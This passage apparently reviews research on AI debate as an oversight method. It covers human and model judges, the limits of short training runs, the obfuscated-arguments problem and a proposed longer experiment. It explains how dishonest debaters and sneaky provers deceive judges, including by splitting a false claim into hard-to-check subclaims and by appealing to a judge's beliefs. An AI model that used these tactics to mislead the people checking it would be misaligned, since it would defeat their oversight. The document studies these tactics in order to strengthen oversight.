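Human judges differ from model judges in their beliefs and habits as well as their ability. Michael and colleagues noted that their human judges began without strong opinions, so their debates couldn't show whether people would give up a mistaken belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this in 2026 with 507 people recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules.

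Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence. After reading a debate or talking to a consultant, they answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. In one debate, the honest debater said that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights and cited Concorde's commercial service. The dishonest one replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

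Most participants judged a single debate or consultancy. In one version, the final question was about a different point within the same subject.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 11 | 18 |

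The gain in the second row is statistically significant, but the gain in the third is not. The debate group began well below 50%, so guessing again might have raised its accuracy somewhat. But guessing again would also have made many right answers wrong, and only four people switched from right to wrong. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker, because the final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.8% come from separate groups, and a gap of that size between such small groups could easily be due to chance.

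Debate helped most where people started out wrong. It raised accuracy among those who held the false general belief from 20% to 44%, which is still not reliable. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. A person overseeing a single persuasive model may therefore become more certain without being better informed.

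### Why the model judges did worse

The study's title is broader than its results. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Other models changed little.

Several of these models already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve than the human judges. The researchers gave the models mistaken beliefs by writing them into the prompt, along with an instruction to change position if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13% to 8% on the questions where its assigned belief was false. The researchers acknowledge that this may reflect how the model followed conflicting instructions more than how it weighed the arguments. Because a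 model told to act as if it holds a mistaken belief differs from a person who holds one, this part of the study doesn't establish that people are easier to correct.

### Panels of judges

The study also tested whether several judges do better than one. The researchers took the majority vote of groups of three people who had read the same debate. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%. When groups discussed the debate instead, accuracy was about 62–63% both before and after the discussion, so the gain from voting did not require discussion.

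Majority voting amplifies whatever tendency the judges already have. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). This is 61% when *p* = 0.576 but only 41% when *p* = 0.44, so a dishonest debater that persuaded most people would do better against a panel of three than against a single judge.

Having a panel of language models vote brought no significant gain, and seven judges did no better than three. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority. Those with the right answer switched somewhat more often than those with the wrong one. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion, but these judges were also assigned different personalities,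 so the gain may not come from using different models.

### Which findings should carry over to people

The advantage of having an opponent is the finding most likely to hold for human judges. People were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in Michael's and Khan's experiments, and in the 2026 study they improved only with debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared the two using judges with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. Its judges gained less from debate than those in the 2026 study, though they also started out more accurate.

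The finding that stronger debaters make the judge more accurate is less certain to carry over to people judging trained debaters. The human evidence comes from the few debaters in Khan's study, which differed in model and best-of-*n* selection but had not trained against a judge. In the 2026 study, the debaters were all the same untrained model, and the researchers say their results describe typical dishonest arguments more than the worst ones a debater could find. The judges in the training runs from 2023 to 2026 were all models, so it is unknown whether people would become less accurate over thousands of training steps, as some frozen model judges did. People may well resist some tricks that fooled those judges and fall for others.

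No one has shown that people improve as a retrained verifier does, because Kirchner's contractors apparently had no comparable training. Michael and colleagues thought that better training for judges would make debate more accurate, but their debaters were not adapting to the judges. A fair comparison with a retrained verifier would give people examples from earlier rounds and then test them on deceptions from a newly trained prover.

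Debaters could also learn to exploit a particular judge's beliefs. The 2026 study never told the debaters what the judges believed. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models tended to defend the position that suited the judge's assigned persona over the one they had favoured beforehand. A debater trained on the verdicts of people who share a mistaken belief would have an even stronger incentive to do this. The 92 people in the debate group never faced a debater trained that way.

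## What can so few training rounds not show?

A trend that held for a few rounds may reverse later, and researchers have not trained deceivers for long or repeated many runs. The table shows how far training went in the main experiments. It leaves out the best-of-*n* studies because they involved no training.

| | Length | Repeated runs | Task | What ended training | Judge updated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
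| Radhakrishnan | Judge tested at steps 0, 25 and 50 | One series of judge snapshots | Questions about stories | Last reported snapshot at step 50 | Yes, alongside the debaters |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Five rounds of attacks, up to 8,000 steps each | One prover–verifier pair in the main result | Grade-school mathematics | Sneaky solutions scored as well as helpful ones, or a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps | Yes, every round |
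| Arnesen and colleagues | Two rounds | One final run analysed | Questions about stories | End of round 2 | No |
| Qwen experiment | Costed at 100 steps per run | One seed | Competition mathematics | Step budget | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Reported as a share of the run | Three baseline seeds, four debate runs with different settings | Competition mathematics | Runs continued past the peak | No |

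Hammond and Adam-Day went further, to eight rounds, as did Kim and Lee.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose each round has the same chance *p* of reversing the trend, independently of the other rounds. The probability of *k* rounds with no reversal is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that would make so clean a record only 5% likely:

*p*_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*).

| Rounds without a reversal | Upper limit on the chance per round |
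|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 50 | 6% |

These limits are not estimates. The true chance may be 1%, but five clean rounds can't distinguish 1% from 40%.

Counting rounds in this calculation is also generous, because a trend needs at least two rounds to compare. Two rounds therefore give only one chance to see a change of direction, and the limit for one clean change is 95%. Plotting more checkpoints within a round adds little, because snapshots of a single model, like those behind Arnesen's accuracy curve, are far from independent.

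### Why the limit is still too low

The formula assumes that late rounds are no more dangerous than early ones. But a more skilled adversary can try things that a weaker one could not, so the chance of a reversal may well grow. Suppose it is 1% in round 1, 2% in round 2, and so on. The chance that the first five rounds are all clean would then be 86%, but the chance that the next 20 are also clean would be about 3%. An experiment that stopped after round 5 would usually look reassuring, but its result would be almost no evidence that training stays clean through round 25.

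More rounds also don't give the adversary more practice if it restarts each time. Each prover in Kirchner's experiments started afresh, so none got more than 8,000 steps of practice at deception, even over five rounds. These rounds therefore tested an increasingly experienced verifier against deceivers with roughly the same amount of training, which favours the verifier.

In the frozen-judge runs of 2026, the debaters trained continuously, so the length of a run does measure the adversary's practice, but there are few runs to compare. The same formula applies to seeds, so if three independent runs all avoid a reversal, the upper limit on the share of runs that would reverse is 63%.

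### What a stopping rule hides

Kirchner's main experiment ended each round once the sneaky prover had caught up with the helpful one, so the next verifier trained on the tricks found by then and not on those a longer search would have found.

If an attack fails within a fixed limit of 8,000 steps, we know only that it needs more than 8,000. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding an exploit in every 1,000 steps. It will still find nothing in 8,000 steps 43% of the time, so one failed attack is weak evidence that the verifier is robust. Five separate attackers with the same chance would all fail only about 1.5% of the time, so five failures would make a 10% chance hard to believe. Real attackers learn as they go, so their chances probably rise with practice, and a short limit overstates the verifier's robustness even more.

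Some changes also have mundane causes that nobody would predict from the earlier curve. The correctness-only prover that Kirchner and colleagues trained for comparison dropped sharply in accuracy at step 8,000 because its solutions had reached the maximum length. The contractors who judged this prover's work saw samples from steps 3,000 and 7,000. If training had also ended at step 7,000, the accuracy curve would have shown no sign of the drop.

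### Curves that have already bent

Trends have reversed even within these short experiments. Under the correctness-gated reward, the sneaky prover's step counts initially fell but later began to rise, so stopping after three rounds would have led to the wrong conclusion about the trend. The weaker judge in the Qwen experiment and Kenton's baseline proposer both did well at first and then got worse.

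The curves bend in both directions, and in each case the early part showed little sign of the change. It would be surprising if the rounds researchers happened to record included every bend.

### Why a level win rate is ambiguous

The win rate in self-play can stay stable while both sides change, if each cancels the other's gains. The cross-play matches that Kenton and colleagues ran between nearby checkpoints can detect steady improvement but may miss a slow cycle.

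Matches between neighbouring checkpoints can show continual progress even when a player ends up where it started. Suppose a critic's tactics shift during training like moves in rock-paper-scissors, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the last is identical to the first. An Elo rating cannot represent this cycle, because it places all players on a single line. Kenton's matches showed no sign of this pattern late in training, but the results would look the same if both players were still changing in ways that made no difference against a near neighbour and a large difference against other opponents. Matches between every pair of checkpoints, including the first and the last, would narrow the possibilities.

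### The obfuscated-arguments problem

An experiment with human debaters gives a reason to expect that strong dishonest debaters will do better than weak ones. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano had fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For example, a debater could no longer make a vague claim and decide later what it meant, because the opponent could question the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. But a dishonest debater could still often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could find the mistake.

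Their example from logic gives a general method for defending a false claim *F*. The dishonest debater chooses another claim *A* that is as likely to be true as false, as far as either debater can tell, and then asserts both that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. The first assertion is wrong if *A* is false and the second is wrong if *A* is true, so exactly one is wrong, but the honest debater doesn't know which.

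The dishonest debater can defend each assertion with the same trick. There are four assertions after the second split and 1,024 after the tenth, and still only one mistake among them. A judge with time to check 20 of these at random would find the mistake about 2% of the time. The honest debater may be certain that *F* is false but can only say that each assertion has about one chance in a thousand of being the mistaken one.

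The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because true conclusions sometimes need them. But a dishonest opponent can respond to a long, sound argument by claiming that it contains an error that is hard to find, and an honest debater has to say the same thing about an obfuscated argument. When Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments about their physics problems, they found that the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in individual steps to reach the right verdict. They thought this was probably unreasonable to ask.

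*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a related problem. Some misleading arguments sound plausible and take a long time to refute, so a dishonest debater can use them to stall until the judge loses patience and goes with a first impression.

Skill matters because refuting such an argument can be much harder than making it. A weak debater will choose subclaims that are obviously false, and a competent opponent will point to them. A stronger one can build what sounds like an honest case from subclaims that are hard for both sides to check. The honest debater also improves, but finding the mistake may require a computation that neither side can do even then. Judge accuracy could therefore rise with debater skill and then fall, and a short experiment with weak debaters would miss the fall. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models than theirs might find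 such strategies.

### Replies to the problem

One reply is that the honest debater should explain why the argument is suspicious, which may work in some cases. Barnes and Christiano's example of the problem is RSA-2048, a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test proves that it has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but would have to factor the number to say which. In this case, the judge might understand that finding factors is much harder than running the test, and so give little weight to the failure to find a mistake. In physics, though, an expert's suspicion often comes from having solved many similar problems, and Barnes doubted that a debater could convey this to a layperson.

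Another reply is to make debaters write out their arguments in full, in steps that a person can check. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, this lets an honest debater win without much more computation than its opponent. But to defend a large program this way, a programmer would have to document why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, explains why this is often impractical: a model may reach an answer by a short route whose human-readable version is too long to produce. Debates that explore only a small part of the long version avoid having to produce all of it, but their most natural designs are again vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

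Prover–estimator debate, which Guan and Hou tried to train, is the most developed reply. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) requires the honest estimator only to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, not to find the flaw. Suppose the prover breaks a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover disputes is probably true, so the estimator's figure is off by only 0.1. The prover's reward is proportional to that error, so it gains little from the obfuscation.

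The honest prover's job becomes harder, because an estimator can also defeat a true argument by doubting many of its steps a little. The protocol therefore guarantees a win only for stable arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's chance of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρε, so a smaller ρ is better. In Brown-Cohen's example, the claim is that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two thirds of them do. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to flip to threaten the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion fails. If the honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are true.

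The guarantees also weaken quickly as debates grow. The honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. With a depth of 3, this is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the ten-step argument. A reward that small would be very hard to detect in noisy training. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. These are worst-case figures, and real debates may go better. An earlier preprint of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

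Researchers who favour debate treat the problem as unsolved in practice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes avoiding it as an active area of research. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) identifies it as the main way a debate could fail to give the same answer as the much longer procedure it stands in for. The sketch expresses optimism about prover–estimator debate but calls for a proof that whatever protocol developers use avoids the problem. It also notes that training can reach only an approximate equilibrium.

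### Has anyone observed it?

People have produced obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they studied. They were less sure how much the tactic helps in free-form debates, where a dishonest person has many easier ways to cause confusion.

In the training runs from 2023 to 2026, the successful deceptions researchers described took other forms, such as one wrong step in otherwise correct work, a stock phrase or a bluff. Guan and Hou's prover learned too little to count as a test.

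This is weak evidence that trained models will not find the tactic, because the tasks left little room for it. A grade-school problem takes only a few steps, and a quotation can often settle a question about a story. The critics in Kenton's main experiment had at most 150 words. One of their prompts came close to the dishonest half of Barnes's symmetry. It instructed a critic that could find no error not to call the solution correct, but to direct the judge to the part that deserved the most attention. Hearing only that a particular part may be wrong gives the judge very little evidence about whether the solution contains an error.

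### A longer test

An experiment to narrow these uncertainties could use competition mathematics, for comparison with earlier work, and formal proofs, where a program can identify which step fails. The debaters would train for 1,000 steps without restarting, regardless of how the judge's accuracy changed. In one arm, the judge would stay frozen. In the other, researchers would retrain it every 20 steps on labelled examples of earlier deceptions, for a total of 50 rounds. Each arm would have five runs with different random seeds.

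At six checkpoints in each run, the researchers would freeze the judge and the honest opponent and train three fresh attackers against them. One would start from the original weights, one would start from the latest dishonest debater, and one would use a different reward. Comparing the first two would show whether earlier rounds of training make deception easier. Each attacker would get the same budget, and the researchers would report failed attacks as "more than 200 steps" instead of dropping them or counting them as a permanent defence. Every saved debater would also play every other, with separate results for the honest and dishonest sides.

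To test for obfuscation, researchers would need to ask the honest debater at each checkpoint how likely the opponent's conclusion is to be false and which step is wrong. If the debater is correctly confident about the conclusion but identifies the flawed step no more often than chance, the opponent's argument is obfuscated. If it can identify the step and the judge still sides with the dishonest debater, the problem is the judge.

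The human judges should be new people whose verdicts played no part in training. They would see attackers' outputs from the first, middle and last checkpoints, in random order and mixed with an equal number of correct ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in the share of deceptions caught, the study would need about 350 judgements of deceptive outputs per checkpoint, and more if each judge's verdicts tend to be similar. Half the judges could first study labelled examples from earlier checkpoints.

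The cost is affordable for models of the size used in the Qwen experiment, whose researchers estimated about $2.50 per training step. At that price, the ten main runs would cost about $25,000 and the 180 attacks, at 200 steps each, another $90,000, not including pay for any human judges.

Researchers would also have to define a reversal before they start. For example, they could count a run as reversed if the share of deceptions the judge catches is at least five percentage points below its peak at two successive checkpoints. Even if none of the five runs in an arm reversed, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the reversal rate would be 45%. Ten runs per arm would lower that limit to 26% but need twice the compute.
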